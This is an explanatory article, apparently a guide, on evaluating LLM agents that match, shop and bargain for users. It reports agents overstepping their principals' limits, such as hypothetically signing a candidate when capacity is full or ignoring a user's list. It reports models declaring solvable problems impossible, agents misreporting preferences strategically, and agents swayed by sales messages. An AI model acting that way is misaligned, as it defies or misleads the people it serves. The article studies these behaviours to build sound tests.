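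| Model | Chain exists, open question | No chain, open question | Chain exists, multiple choice | No chain, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 0% | 33% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 17% | 97% | 10% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 23% | 100% | 10% | 100% |

GPT-5.2 looks excellent in the second column, but its results in the first show that it often gave up before it found a chain. Claude made the opposite error, and the extra option pushed it towards giving up too early. Only Gemini got everything right with multiple choice. In that format, all four models would have scored perfectly on a test with only undetermined questions.

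Warnings in the prompt had a similar effect. A general warning that preferences may not settle the answer raised GPT-5.2's score on undetermined comparisons of groups from 0% to 80%, but lowered its score on determined ones from 100% to 43%. Worked examples did better for some models, as long as they showed the same kind of gap as the question. Claude recognised 97% of questions about a missing item when the examples showed that gap, but none when the examples were about groups. Most users don't know in advance which gap their instructions contain, so they can't choose the right examples.

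### Problems that have no solution

A market can also lack the kind of outcome the user asked for even when preferences are complete. Ties can leave it with no strongly stable or super-stable matching, as described in the previous section. Hosseini and colleagues gave the models 30 markets that had a super-stable matching and 30 that didn't, at each of two sizes, and told them to return an empty answer if none existed.

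| Respondent | Solvable, 10 per side | Unsolvable, 10 per side | Solvable, 30 per side | Unsolvable, 30 per side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 87% | 65% | 0% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 23% | 73% | 0% | 40% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 3% | 87% | 0% | 97% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 7% | 0% | 53% |
| Always answers "none exists" | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

With 30 cases on each side, GPT-5.2 and gpt-oss are hard to distinguish from the hypothetical last row. Their 97% on the unsolvable cases would look impressive in a report that left out the solvable ones. In many of these answers, the models probably declared the problem impossible because it was difficult.

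Removing the permission to return nothing created a different problem. With the permission, GPT-5.2 argued convincingly that no solution existed for 24 of 30 unsolvable markets in a related task, where ten people trade houses they already own. Without it, GPT-5.2 made 180 attempts at unsolvable problems of several kinds and never explicitly said that no solution existed. A tester who used only one of the two prompts would have drawn the wrong conclusion about what the model could do.

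Scoring can also hide this. When the prompt didn't offer the option of an empty answer, Hosseini and colleagues counted any output that wasn't a usable matching as correct for an unsolvable market, unless the model ran out of time. Under that rule, GPT-5.2 scored 83% on super-stability with 30 participants per side. It's safer to give credit only for an explicit statement that no solution exists, and to record garbled output in a separate column.

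In another, easier task, models had to pick a valid matching from a short menu. They only had to check each candidate, yet they often chose an invalid one when a valid one was available. Most of the mistakes were near misses, such as choosing a matching that was only weakly stable when asked for a strongly stable one.

When "none of the above" was an option, no model chose it if a valid candidate was present, so the earlier tendency to declare solvable problems impossible did not appear here. But when every candidate was wrong, GPT-5.2 chose "none of the above" only 61% of the time, Gemini 59%, gpt-oss 56% and Claude 3%. An agent that behaved as Claude did here would risk choosing an unsuitable flat when none available met the user's conditions.

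### What feedback and code can fix

Fauchard and colleagues tested whether a model does better when told about its mistakes. They gave it up to five attempts per market and told it how many places were over capacity and how many blocking pairs there were. Llama 70B's last answers were feasible 85% of the time, up from 63% on the first attempt, and stable 11% of the time, up from 5%, but later attempts were sometimes worse than earlier ones. Some of the gain may have come from having more tries. A tester could check this by letting the model answer five times without feedback and seeing how often at least one answer is stable.

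The published figures for QwQ's repeated attempts are hard to use. With the expert prompt, its "best" attempts were stable slightly less often than its "last" attempts. That can't happen if both come from the same runs and "best" means the attempt that met the most criteria. Its first-attempt figures don't have this problem.

Hosseini and colleagues gave more detailed feedback, naming the pairs or groups that blocked a proposed solution, and allowed two retries. This helped a lot with trading houses but hardly at all with two-sided matching. In the matching task, the models tended to answer at first that no solution existed, so there were no blocking pairs to report. Feedback that a solution did exist was rarely enough for the models to find it.

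Letting the models write and run code made a bigger difference. It removed every size-related error on questions that the preferences settled. It also helped with super-stable matchings in smaller markets. GPT-5.2 handled all 20 test markets correctly when each side had ten participants, 18 of 20 when each had 30, and one of 20 when each had 50.

The programs show why. With ten on each side, GPT-5.2 tried a standard method, checked the result and, if the check failed, went through all of the roughly 3.6 million possible matchings. With 30 on each side there are more than 10³² matchings, too many to go through, so it switched to a cleverer search. With 50, it attempted the known efficient algorithm but left out a step, and most runs hit the 20-minute limit. A correct version of that algorithm would have handled all three sizes.

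Writing code did not help the models with undetermined questions. When they wrote programs to compare groups that the ranking doesn't order, or to rank items missing from a list, every answer was wrong. The models had written the unstated assumption into the program. For North, a line of code might sort each pair from best to worst and prefer the pair with the better first member. The program would then choose {Ana, Dev} every time, and a reader could easily mistake this consistency for accuracy. The only advantage of code is that someone who reads it can find the assumption, which a bare answer doesn't show.

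### Why the checker should be an ordinary program

Wherever the specification is precise enough, an ordinary program should decide whether an outcome passes, rather than the language model. This applies to everything in the previous three sections. The models made mistakes in looking for blocking pairs, choosing from a menu of finished answers, and even counting. When asked how many participants preferred one option to another, which a program can count with a loop, GPT-5.2 was right every time with 50 participants but only 40% of the time with 100.

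Using several models as judges doesn't remove the problem. Hosseini and colleagues scored the answers with programs and used models only to identify the strategy each answer's explanation described. The three models all agreed on about 95% of explanations for two kinds of problem, but on only 43% for strongly stable matching, where it is hard to tell a textbook argument from an unusual valid one.

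A model can still help write the checker, but the tester should then compare the checker with a brute-force program on small markets. The test cases should include some where the right result is "undetermined" or "no solution exists", because a model is most likely to leave out the branches that handle them. In the code experiment, models often checked whether a matching existed, but never whether the preferences were enough to determine the answer.

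The rule matters more than the percentages, because newer models have superseded all the models tested in the four studies. OpenAI alone has since released GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. Hosseini and colleagues used two newer models, GPT-5.6-Luna and Gemini-3.5-Flash, but only as additional judges.

Newer models can probably solve larger markets, but it's less clear that they will be better at noticing what a user hasn't said. GPT-5.2 was much better than the other three models at finding super-stable matchings in small markets, but barely better at recognising that a ranking doesn't settle a choice between groups. Someone adopting a new model should test the two skills separately, with fresh markets.

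### Ability and compliance

All of these tests measure whether a model can work out the right answer. They don't show whether an agent will act on it when it has tools, a long task, and an easier way to finish.

To separate the two, a tester can use the same case twice. The first time, the tester gives the model a puzzle, asking whether North, which has two places and has signed Ana and Cara, may also sign Ben. The second time, the model acts as North's agent, with access to the contracts and a message from Ben's agent asking for an answer today. If the model gets the puzzle wrong and also signs Ben, it may only have miscounted, and a ledger or a better model could prevent the mistake. If it gets the puzzle right but still signs Ben, it was able to work out that North was full, and no score on matching problems would have revealed the risk.

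A small model that fails nearly every test in this section might still reliably respect a user's limits. To refuse a post at South, Dev's agent doesn't need to find a stable matching. It only needs to read Dev's list, which has one name on it, and keep to it. A much stronger model might accept the post anyway, on the assumption that Dev would rather have some job than none.

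## Finding out which agent caused a bad outcome

In the faulty clinic outcome, Ben and Dev work at North, Ana works at South, and Cara has no post. Cara and North are a blocking pair, so two principals missed a deal that both wanted. The outcome doesn't show which agent failed. Cara's agent may never have applied, North's agent may have turned her down, or the application may have got lost. Cara should replace her agent in the first case and keep it in the other two.

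### Three tests for one principal

The easiest test is to look for blocking pairs that include the principal. Here it narrows the search from six agents to two, because Ana, Ben, Dev and South don't belong to any blocking pair.

But an agent can also fail its principal when the outcome is stable. Suppose a central program runs deferred acceptance with the applicants proposing, and Ana's agent submits her list in reverse order, with North first. North takes Ana and Cara, and Ben ends up at South. This is one of the market's two stable outcomes, so no pair blocks it, but Ana has lost her first choice.

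The second test catches this mistake. The checker reruns the procedure with the principal's true list, taken from the specification, and leaves every other report unchanged. In the rerun Ana gets South, so she missed that post because of her agent's list.

Two different mistakes could have left Cara without a post under the same procedure. Her agent may have listed only South, in which case rerunning the procedure with her true list gives her the post at North. Or North's agent may have left Cara off its list. In that case her own agent did nothing wrong, so rerunning with her true list changes nothing, but rerunning with North's true list gives the post at North to Cara instead of Dev.

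If both agents made these mistakes, rerunning with only one list corrected doesn't change the outcome. Cara still gets rejected by North's agent if only her list is corrected, and she never applies to North if only North's list is corrected. A checker that tried one correction at a time would find neither agent at fault, so it should also try correcting both lists together.

When agents negotiate freely, there is no procedure to rerun, so the third test is to replace the agent with a reference agent, a simple rule-based program that follows the specification exactly, and run the market again. Cara's reference agent would apply to North, try South if North rejected her, and accept the best offer it got. North's would keep the two best applicants it heard from and reject the rest.

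| Replace only Cara's agent | Replace only North's agent | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Cara gets North | Cara still has no post | Cara's agent failed |
| Cara still has no post | Cara gets North | North's agent failed |
| Cara still has no post | Cara still has no post | Both failed, or the fault is elsewhere; replace both to find out |
| Cara gets North | Cara gets North | Either could have prevented it, for example if one wrote a vague application and the other misread it |

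LLM agents don't behave the same way every time, so one run of each combination isn't enough. A tester needs about 32 runs of each agent to have an 80% chance of telling a 60% success rate from a 90% one. An agent that does worse than a simple program has a clear problem, but one that does as well may still have missed a better deal that required some persuasion.

### What the log must contain

Outside a simulation, nobody can run Cara's job search again, so the checker has to rely on the action log.

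| What the log shows | Where the fault lies |
|---|---|
| Cara's agent never applied to North | Cara's agent |
| North offered a post, and Cara's agent declined it or let it expire | Cara's agent |
| The application left Cara's agent but never reached North's | The system that carries the messages |
| North's agent rejected Cara while it had a free post or could still drop Dev | North's agent |
| The application arrived after North had signed a binding contract with Dev | Depends on the deadlines and on when each agent could have acted |
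| North's director had told the agent not to hire Cara | Neither agent; the checker has the wrong list for North |

To distinguish these cases, the log must record when each message left one agent and when it reached the other. It must also record the status of every offer and contract at each point, and the instructions in force. Cara's half of the log is enough for the first two rows. If she applied and heard nothing, she also needs North's half, because a lost application and one that North's agent ignored look the same from her side.

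Researchers who study teams of LLM agents call this problem failure attribution, but they don't all define it the same way. *DCFA* (2026) looks for the earliest mistake whose correction could have reversed the failure. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) looks for the earliest step after which failure was inevitable and blames the agent that acted at that step.

Suppose North has already signed Ben. Cara's agent forgets to apply on Monday, and North's agent gives the last post to Dev on Tuesday. Cara would have got the post if her agent had applied on Monday, so her agent is at fault under the first definition. But her agent could still have applied on Tuesday morning, so failure became inevitable only when North signed Dev. Under the second definition, the fault therefore lies with North's agent, which had never heard from Cara. The first answer seems much fairer here. However, several mistakes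 in one log can meet the first definition, and *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) takes the earliest by convention.

Both definitions assume a team with one shared task, but agents in a market have different principals. If Dev's agent had never applied, North might have had a post left for Cara. Dev's agent contributed to her bad result in that sense, but it did exactly what Dev wanted. The checker should therefore work out what would have happened if each agent had followed its own principal's specification. This is why the reference agent is a better comparison than an arbitrary change that would have helped Cara.

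Asking a model to read the log and identify the agent that caused the failure is unreliable. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested three automated methods on failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems. The best method for identifying the agent was right in 53.5% of cases, and the best for identifying the step was right in 14.2%. Newer models would probably do better, but *DCFA* still describes poor performance on long logs as a weakness of existing methods. An ordinary program can answer most of the questions in the table above by comparing times and contracts.

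### When a truthful report is the right test

A procedure is strategy-proof for one side of a market if no participant on that side can gain by misreporting preferences, whatever the others report. In symbols, let φ(P, R) be participant a's result when a submits list P and everyone else submits the lists R. If P is a's true list, then

φ(P, R) ⪰ₐ φ(Q, R) for every false list Q and every R,

where "x ⪰ₐ y" means that a likes x at least as much as y.

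Deferred acceptance with the applicants proposing is strategy-proof for applicants. The main reason is that an applicant loses nothing by trying for a long shot first. The clinics further down her list hold their places only provisionally, and will drop somebody they like less when she applies. (A full proof also has to show that a false list can't send other applicants elsewhere in a way that frees a better place for her.)

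This makes an applicant's agent easy to check. The program compares the list the agent submitted with the list in the specification. Any difference is a fault, because it can't have helped the applicant and might have hurt them. The rerun then shows whether it did. If Ben's agent lists only North, Ben still gets North, so the omission doesn't hurt him this time. If North had filled both posts with people it preferred, he would have had no post instead of one at South.

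Harmless misreports seem to be common among people. In *Experimental School Choice with Parents*, Freer, Klein and Ortega (2026) paid parents according to which of seven schools they got. Only 26% of parents under deferred acceptance submitted their true ranking, but most of the false rankings made no difference to the result, and none improved it. A checker should therefore report misreports separately from the harm they cause. A count of misreports alone would greatly overstate the harm to these parents, while a checker that measured only harm would pass an agent that misreported but got lucky.

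For the clinics, the comparison of lists doesn't settle the matter, because a clinic can gain from a false list.

### How South gains by leaving out Ana

Suppose again that the applicants propose. If all the lists are true, South gets Ana, its second choice. Now South's agent reports that only Ben is acceptable.

| Round | Applications | What the clinics do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ana to South; Ben, Cara and Dev to North | South rejects Ana; North holds Cara and Ben and rejects Dev |
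| 2 | Ana to North | North holds Ana and Cara and rejects Ben |
| 3 | Ben to South | South holds Ben |

The procedure ends with the same stable outcome as when the clinics propose. South gets its first choice and North does better too, but Ana and Ben each lose their first choice.

Testing this outcome for stability would not reveal the false list. Ana's agent also passes every test, because it submitted her true list, as a reference agent would have. To explain why Ana lost South, the checker has to rerun the procedure with each of the other participants' true lists in turn, and only South's true list changes the outcome.

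An auditor can find the most that South could have gained from a false list by trying only dropping strategies, which leave out some acceptable applicants but keep the rest in their true order. *Reciprocating Preferences Stablize Matching* (2010) restates a result by Kojima and Pathak that, for any false list, some dropping strategy does at least as well for the college. South has four acceptable applicants, so there are 16 lists to try, including the true one and the empty one, instead of 65.

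South's plan was also risky. If North had had three posts, it would have taken Ana in round 2 and dropped Dev instead of Ben. With Ben still at North, South would have had nobody, although a true list would have got it Ana. Aziz and colleagues note that a college risks ending up with no one when it leaves people off its list. In the markets they study, a false ranking that still names everyone at least guarantees the college a match.

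*It's Not All Black and White* (2025) examines how much an agent needs to know to avoid that risk. The paper calls a false list safe if it can't leave the participant worse off, whatever the unknown reports are. Under deferred acceptance, a participant who knows none of the others' reports has no safe false list, but knowing three can be enough for someone on the receiving side.

If the clinics proposed instead, applicants could gain by misreporting, and a clinic with several places, such as North, might still gain too. Roth proved that no procedure can always produce a stable outcome and also be strategy-proof for everyone.

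### Honest reporting or the principal's advantage

Whether South's agent served its principal well depends on what South's director would have wanted. An agent's job is to get its principal a good result, and this one got the best result possible. The false list broke no promise to Ana, who had no right to a post at South, and it left the outcome stable. Other clinics' agents may well submit false lists too. *The Influence of One Strategic Agent on the Core of Stable Matchings* (2018) argues that, when participants don't know each other's exact preferences, almost everyone on the receiving side can gain by misreporting if the others on that side are honest. Once one of them shortens its list, many of the others already benefit, as North did here, so they have less to gain by misreporting.

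However, the gain left Ana and Ben worse off. In *School Choice with Consent*, Cerrone, Hermstrüwer and Kesten (2024) explain that strategy-proofness levels the playing field, because sophisticated applicants can't gain by making less sophisticated ones worse off. If agents may lie whenever it helps their principals, the best posts and candidates will tend to go to whoever can afford the most capable agent. Permission to lie also makes an agent harder to check, because when its list differs from the principal's, the checker can't immediately tell whether the agent lied strategically or made a mistake.

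A false list should probably count as a breach, even when it gets a better result, unless the principal has explicitly allowed it. If the plan fails, the director has to explain an empty post, and she may have reasons for staying honest that the agent doesn't know about. An instruction to "get us the best person you can" doesn't settle whether the agent may submit a false list, so the agent should ask. Her permission still wouldn't be enough if the market's rules required true lists.

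### Five procedures against free negotiation

Hoshino and colleagues tested how LLM agents behave when they can misreport. Each market had five proposers and five receivers, with one place each. Every agent knew everyone's preferences, which made lying as easy as possible. They tested GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on five sets of preferences, with the same task described as a job market, high-school admissions or nursery places.

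In two versions of the market, the agents negotiated freely for up to 30 rounds. One paired them at random in each round, and the other let the proposers choose whom to write to. In the remaining five versions, each proposer submitted a ranking and a program matched the agents.

| Procedure | How it works | Always stable if reports are true? | Strategy-proof for proposers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deferred acceptance | Receivers hold their best offers until no proposals remain | Yes | Yes |
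| Efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance | Finds proposers who briefly held a place, kept somebody out and then lost it; deletes that place from their lists and reruns | No | No |
| Boston mechanism | Like deferred acceptance, but every acceptance is final | No | No |
| Random serial dictatorship | Proposers choose in random order from what is left | No | Yes |
| Top trading cycles | Proposers trade places where they have priority | No | Yes |

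The clinic example shows how top trading cycles work. Ana points to South, her first choice, and South points to Ben, whom it ranks first. Ben points to North, and North points to Ana, which closes the loop. Ana and Ben trade priorities, and each gets their first choice. Cara then gets North's other post.

The Boston mechanism rewards lying because a place can be filled before an applicant is considered for it. Suppose North had only one post. Cara would get it, and South would already have given its post to Ana, even though South ranks Ben first. Ben could have got South's post by listing South first. Featherstone and Niederle (2016) note that many experiments have found people misreporting under this mechanism.

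Hoshino and colleagues ran 21,000 trials, 100 for each combination of market, model, description and preferences. Deferred acceptance produced a stable outcome in at least 86% of trials in every setting. Negotiation with randomly assigned partners never did so in more than 60%. When proposers chose their own partners, the rate was mostly below 70% but reached 99% or 100% in three settings, so free negotiation can work in some markets.

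One likely reason for the gap is that acceptances were final in the negotiations. An agent that accepted early couldn't switch to a better match later, whereas deferred acceptance keeps every match provisional until the end. The negotiations also depended on many more decisions by the models. In the five procedures, each proposer made one decision, and the program used receiver rankings supplied by the experimenters.

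Failures are easier to trace under deferred acceptance than in negotiation. Deferred acceptance always produces a stable outcome when all the lists are true, and the receivers' lists were true, so at least one proposer must have misreported in every unstable trial. An unstable negotiation could be the fault of a proposer, a receiver or both. To find out which, somebody would have to read the messages or replace the agents one at a time.

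### When LLM agents tell the truth

Agents reported truthfully close to 100% of the time in most settings under deferred acceptance and in all settings under random serial dictatorship. They did so far less often under the Boston mechanism, where agents that misreported often got a better partner than they would have if everyone had been truthful. Under the efficiency-adjusted procedure, misreporting often left the agent worse off, even in markets where a different lie would have helped.

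Truthfulness was also lower under top trading cycles, although no lie can help there. Gemini's rate was mostly between 70% and 90%, below its rate under the efficiency-adjusted procedure, which isn't strategy-proof. GPT-5.2 mostly showed the reverse. Hoshino and colleagues suggest that the agents may have misunderstood the more complex rules or tried to be too clever. Either way, an agent that misreports under top trading cycles has made a mistake, which can't be justified as serving the principal.

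Describing the market as a job market made the agents less truthful. Across all markets, their average rate of truthfulness was 58% with the job wording and 62% with each of the other two wordings. The share of efficient outcomes, in which no proposer could do better without another doing worse, fell from 67% to 60%. The effect was clearest with GPT-5.2. The preferences and rules were the same under every wording, so a tester who wants to know how an agent will behave in a job market should describe the test as a job market.

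### The comparison with people

Hoshino and colleagues compared LLM agents with experiments on people for two sets of preferences. Truthful reporting by the LLM agents averaged 95% under deferred acceptance, where lying can't help, and 87% under the efficiency-adjusted procedure, where it can. For people, it rose from about 55% under deferred acceptance to about 70% under the efficiency-adjusted procedure.

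The human figures come from Cerrone and colleagues, whose participants also knew everyone's preferences and weren't advised to be truthful. The comparison for deferred acceptance is reasonable, though the people played 20 rounds and each LLM agent decided once. The other comparison is weaker because, in these two markets, Cerrone and colleagues let people decide whether to give up a priority that couldn't help them, whereas the LLM agents had to give it up.

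The size of the gap also depends on which people the models are compared with. Freer and colleagues list earlier experiments in which the rate of truthful reporting under deferred acceptance ranged from 16% to above 90%. The LLM agents would lead the parents in Freer and colleagues' own study, whose rate was 26%, by almost 70 points, but they would have almost no lead over the most truthful groups.

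The models may also have known the answer already. Some agents mentioned the name of the procedure or its best strategy in their reasoning, although the instructions contained neither. Hermstrüwer (2019), in *Transparency and Fairness in School Choice Mechanisms*, found that people are more truthful under deferred acceptance when they learn which strategy is best for them. It might therefore be fairer to compare LLM agents with people who have had that advice. Testing the models on an unfamiliar procedure would also be useful, because they couldn't rely on what they have read.

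### How far the results reach

The experiment covers two models, and GPT-5.2 ran with reasoning set to "none", so models that think before answering might behave differently. The 100 trials in each setting repeated the same market, so they show how consistent the agents were but not how they would handle new preferences. There was only one place each, so no agent had to count places or compare groups, as North's agent does. The agents had full information, which made lying easier than usual but also meant they didn't have to find out what anyone wanted.

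The example instructions that Hoshino and colleagues print for deferred acceptance include the extra step from the efficiency-adjusted procedure, so it is unclear what text the agents received. This may be a printing error, since the agents behaved differently under the two procedures. If the agents did receive that text, the 95% figure doesn't describe how they respond to ordinary deferred acceptance.

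The experiment also can't show whether an LLM agent would do what South's agent did, because only the proposers submitted lists. A tester could find out in the clinic market by giving South's agent everyone's preferences and asking it for a list. The only false lists that would improve South's result are those that leave out Ana and keep Ben, so a program could easily recognise them.

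## Checking preferences in shopping and bargaining

The tests in the last two sections require both sides to have rankings, but in most delegated tasks they don't. When Cara's agent buys headphones, the shop doesn't rank its customers, so there are no blocking pairs to look for. A checker can use four other tests.

| Test | What the checker does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Paired runs | Changes one stated preference and compares the choices | The response can go in the right direction but be far too strong |
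| Best available outcome | Compares the result with the best one the agent could have got | Needs a list of the options and a way to score them |
| Consistency | Looks for choices that contradict each other | A consistently wrong agent passes |
| Conduct | Searches the log for breaches of duty | A well-behaved agent can still get a poor deal |

### Changing one preference at a time

In a paired run, the tester gives the agent two versions of the same task that differ only in one statement about the user. The products, their prices and their order stay the same. The tester writes down beforehand which way the agent's choice should shift, then runs both versions many times to tell a real change from chance.

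In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025) ran this test on six models in a simulated online shop. The agent had two similar products open in separate tabs and had to put one in the cart. The researchers added a short description of the user, such as "The user is on a tight budget" or "The user is willing to pay more for a better product." Other descriptions covered trust in customer ratings and expert recommendations.

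The agents responded in the right direction, but the response was nearly all-or-nothing. If the user valued expert advice, they almost always chose the product with an expert recommendation, and price and ratings mostly stopped mattering. If the user distrusted experts, the recommendation had almost no effect and sometimes made the agent less likely to choose the product. Descriptions of the user's attitude to price and ratings had similar effects.

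It is hard to say whether this was a mistake. Someone on a tight budget probably wouldn't accept a much worse product to save a few cents, but we can't tell from the description how much quality they would give up, so we can't determine the size of the right response.

A numerical trade-off allows a stricter test. Cara has said that a private garden makes up for ten minutes of travel. Suppose the tester offers her agent two flats at the same rent, one without a garden and 20 minutes from work, and one with a garden and a longer journey. The agent should recommend the garden flat for journeys of up to 30 minutes and the other flat beyond that. If the tester changes Cara's ten minutes to five, the agent should switch at 25 minutes.

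An agent that always picks a flat with a garden when the user mentions one would pass an ordinary paired run. If the garden flat is 22 minutes away, the agent would correctly recommend it when Cara's request includes the garden and the nearer flat when it doesn't. Its mistake appears only when the journey is longer, because it would still recommend the garden flat at 33 minutes.

### The order of the options and the seller's sales pitch

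A tester can also change something that shouldn't matter to the user, such as the order of the tabs. If an agent chooses headphones A when A comes first and B when B comes first, at least one of those choices wasn't based on the user's preferences.

In their main experiment, Cherep and colleagues gave 17 models no information about the user. Their software could edit a page before the agent received it, for example by adding "This product is a best seller!" to either product. They also recruited 30 people to choose between the same pairs of products. The table shows how many percentage points each feature added to a product's chance of ending up in the cart.

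| Chooser | Seen first | Higher rating | Lower price | Added sales message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | +16.7 | +61.8 | +24.5 | +13.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −9.2 | +46.7 | +32.5 | +37.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −2.0 | +48.8 | +33.8 | +31.2 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | +88.8 | +2.9 | −0.9 | +0.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | −35.4 | +7.8 | +9.0 | +0.7 |
| People | +4.0 | +5.0 | +9.4 | +9.9 |

GPT-4.1 Nano put the first product it saw in the cart nearly every time, so a test that measured only its response to sales messages would have made it seem hard to influence.

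Cherep and colleagues conclude that the agents are much more biased than people. The columns for ratings and price are weak evidence of that, because a higher rating or a lower price is a sensible reason to choose a product when there are no other instructions. The human figures are also averages over people with different tastes, while a single model is more like one shopper with one set of tastes. If half the participants always bought the cheaper product and half always bought the more expensive one, the average effect of price would be zero, even though all of them cared about it.

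The order effects are harder to defend, and they became more common when the researchers chose products with equal ratings, or made the prices equal too. In both cases, 13 of the 17 models responded to the order, usually by favouring the product they saw second. A user who has no preference between two products loses little, but a website that controls the order could direct a lot of sales to whichever seller pays for the better position.

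Sales messages also had more influence when the products were otherwise alike. With equal ratings and prices, a message raised GPT-5's chance of choosing a product by 53 points, compared with 13 in the table. Averaged over all the models, the most effective message presented the product as the top pick of Wirecutter, a product-review site. "Buy 1 Get 1 Free" came second. Neither message is necessarily a trick, since a real recommendation is useful information and a second item is worth having if the user needs two. A test for manipulation should therefore use a message that the user has given the agent a reason to ignore. The description of a user who distrusts experts gave the agent such a reason, and it worked.

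The study used text-only choices between two products, and newer models have replaced most of those it tested. But anyone with access to an agent can easily repeat the test by swapping the order of two options and seeing whether the answer changes.

### What the agent's shopping gives away

An agent that responds well to a description of its user also lets the seller learn about that user. Alavi and Nozari tested this with the headphones mentioned earlier. They wrote six consumer profiles that mentioned no amount but were meant to suggest people who would pay at most $50, $100, $150, $200, $300 or $500. A buyer agent with one of these profiles talked to a seller's agent for up to four turns. Another model then read the conversation and estimated the most the buyer would pay.

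Its estimates rose by about $1 for every extra dollar in the intended amount. They were still off by an average of $48, but the average estimates ranked the six shoppers correctly. In a second version, the agent had a numerical budget instead of a description of the user, and was told to keep the budget secret. The estimates then rose by only 21 cents for every extra dollar, and the average error was $92.

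| Instruction | Rise in estimate per extra dollar | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the user, no amount | $1.00 | $48 |
| Secret numerical budget, no description | $0.21 | $92 |

Removing every mention of the buyer's job, lifestyle and possessions from the conversations barely helped, and the estimates still rose by 93 cents per dollar. The agent revealed the information through the features it asked about and the price differences it raised concerns about. A check that searches the log for forbidden facts, as Liu's does, would miss these disclosures.

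As a paired run, this is a good result, because the agents shopped differently when the user changed. But Alavi and Nozari measured what a seller could infer, not whether the headphones suited the users. The profiles also didn't describe real people. Language models produced both the conversations and the estimates, so shared stereotypes about what students and consultants spend may have made the estimates more accurate than they would be for real customers.

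Alavi and Nozari argue that no instruction to the agent can stop this leak, and they propose changes to the system around it, such as an intermediary that hides who is shopping. Their evidence shows that deleting revealing phrases doesn't work, but it is less relevant to an agent that asks every seller the same questions, whoever the user is. Such an agent would probably reveal less but shop less well. For Cara, it makes sense to give the agent only the details that affect which headphones suit her, and to have it collect fixed prices before it talks to any seller.

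### Comparison with the best available outcome

Paired runs show how an agent responds to preferences, but not how much better its choice could have been. To measure that, a checker lists the options that were available when the agent acted, removes those that break a hard limit, and scores the rest by the user's stated preferences. The checker then subtracts the score of the agent's choice from the best score on the list.

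In bargaining, a convenient measure is the share of the available gain that the agent won:

share = (v − r) / (v* − r),

where v is the value of the deal, r is the worst value the principal would accept, and v* is the best value the agent could have reached. If the owner of the bicycle won't go below $250, the best possible price was $350 and the agent sold it for $310, the share is 60/100, or 60%.

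The weakness is that v* is usually unknown. A buyer who would have paid $350 has no reason to admit it, and nobody can list every pair of headphones on sale. Judging an agent in hindsight can also be unfair. An agent that checked three shops shouldn't fail because a fourth, which it had no reason to visit, was holding a clearance sale. Comparing the agent with a simple program that had the same information, as well as with the best outcome, is therefore useful.

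A tester can know v* in an invented market. Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) is a simulated market in which agents for consumers and businesses find each other, ask questions, negotiate and complete purchases. It uses synthetic consumers and businesses to measure the economic gains, and one of its aims is to compare current agents with ideal ones. Because it covers the whole purchase, a tester can check whether an agent missed the best seller during the search or found it but chose another.

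*CalBench* (Zou, Yao and colleagues, 2026) makes the comparison for calendars. Five agents each manage a private calendar with 16 slots and must schedule five meetings, one after another, with three participants in each. Most slots are already filled. Moving an errand or an earlier meeting counts as disruption, and some commitments can't move at all. The agents can only send each other messages, but a solver with all five calendars computes the schedule with the least total disruption. An agent's excess cost is the disruption to its user beyond that user's share in the solver's schedule.

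The table shows five of the seven models in the version where moving some errands carries a higher penalty than moving others. The last column shows, in slots, how much the other agents learned about the user's calendar.

| Model | Meetings scheduled | Excess cost | Information revealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 77% | 1.49 | 4.6 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77% | 0.24 | 3.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82% | 0.36 | 8.1 |
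| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 84% | 0.43 | 12.9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 84% | 0.38 | 15.3 |

GPT-5.4 Mini and Llama 4 Maverick scheduled the same share of meetings, but GPT-5.4 Mini caused its users about six times as much avoidable disruption. Counting only completed meetings would have missed this difference. Sending more messages didn't reliably reduce the disruption.

These figures cover only the meetings that the agents scheduled, so an agent that scheduled nothing would have no excess cost. Zou and colleagues therefore also calculate a version that adds a penalty for every missed meeting, based on the cost of the worst complete schedule.

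Another difficulty is that the agents saw different costs from the ones used to score them. In early tests, models often treated costs of 1, 2 and 3 as much the same, so the researchers showed them 1, 10 and 100 instead, but scored the results on the original scale. Suppose one slot requires three people to each move a low-cost errand, while another requires one person to move a medium-cost errand. The agents see totals of 3 and 10 and should choose the first slot. On the scoring scale the totals are 3 and 2, so the same choice counts as a mistake. Some of the excess cost may therefore come from agents that followed the costs they were shown, which a fair test has to use for scoring too.

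The lowest-cost schedule for the group also isn't the best for each user. An agent that pushed all the disruption onto the other four would have no excess cost, so Zou and colleagues separately measure how evenly the disruption is shared. Someone checking a single user's agent has to decide which comparison the user would want. Most people would probably accept some inconvenience to keep their colleagues happy, but few write down that preference.

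### Choices that contradict each other

A checker can test whether an agent's choices are consistent with one another without knowing the user's preferences or the best outcome. Economists call this a revealed preference test, because it treats each purchase as evidence that the buyer liked it at least as much as anything else they could have bought with the same money.

Suppose Cara's agent has 10 to spend on coffee and tea each week, and the prices change.

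| Week | Price of coffee | Price of tea | Agent buys | Cost | Cost of the other week's basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 coffee, 2 tea | 10 | 8 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 coffee, 4 tea | 10 | 8 |

In week 1, the agent could have bought 2 coffee and 4 tea for 8, but it chose 4 coffee and 2 tea. In week 2, it chose 2 coffee and 4 tea, although 4 coffee and 2 tea now cost only 8, so the two choices contradict each other.

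Liking both baskets equally can't explain the agent's choices. In week 1, it could have bought week 2's basket and spent the remaining 2 on another coffee, for a total of 3 coffee and 4 tea. That is better than week 2's basket alone, so it would also be better than the basket the agent bought if it liked the two equally. This assumes only that Cara has a use for more of either drink.

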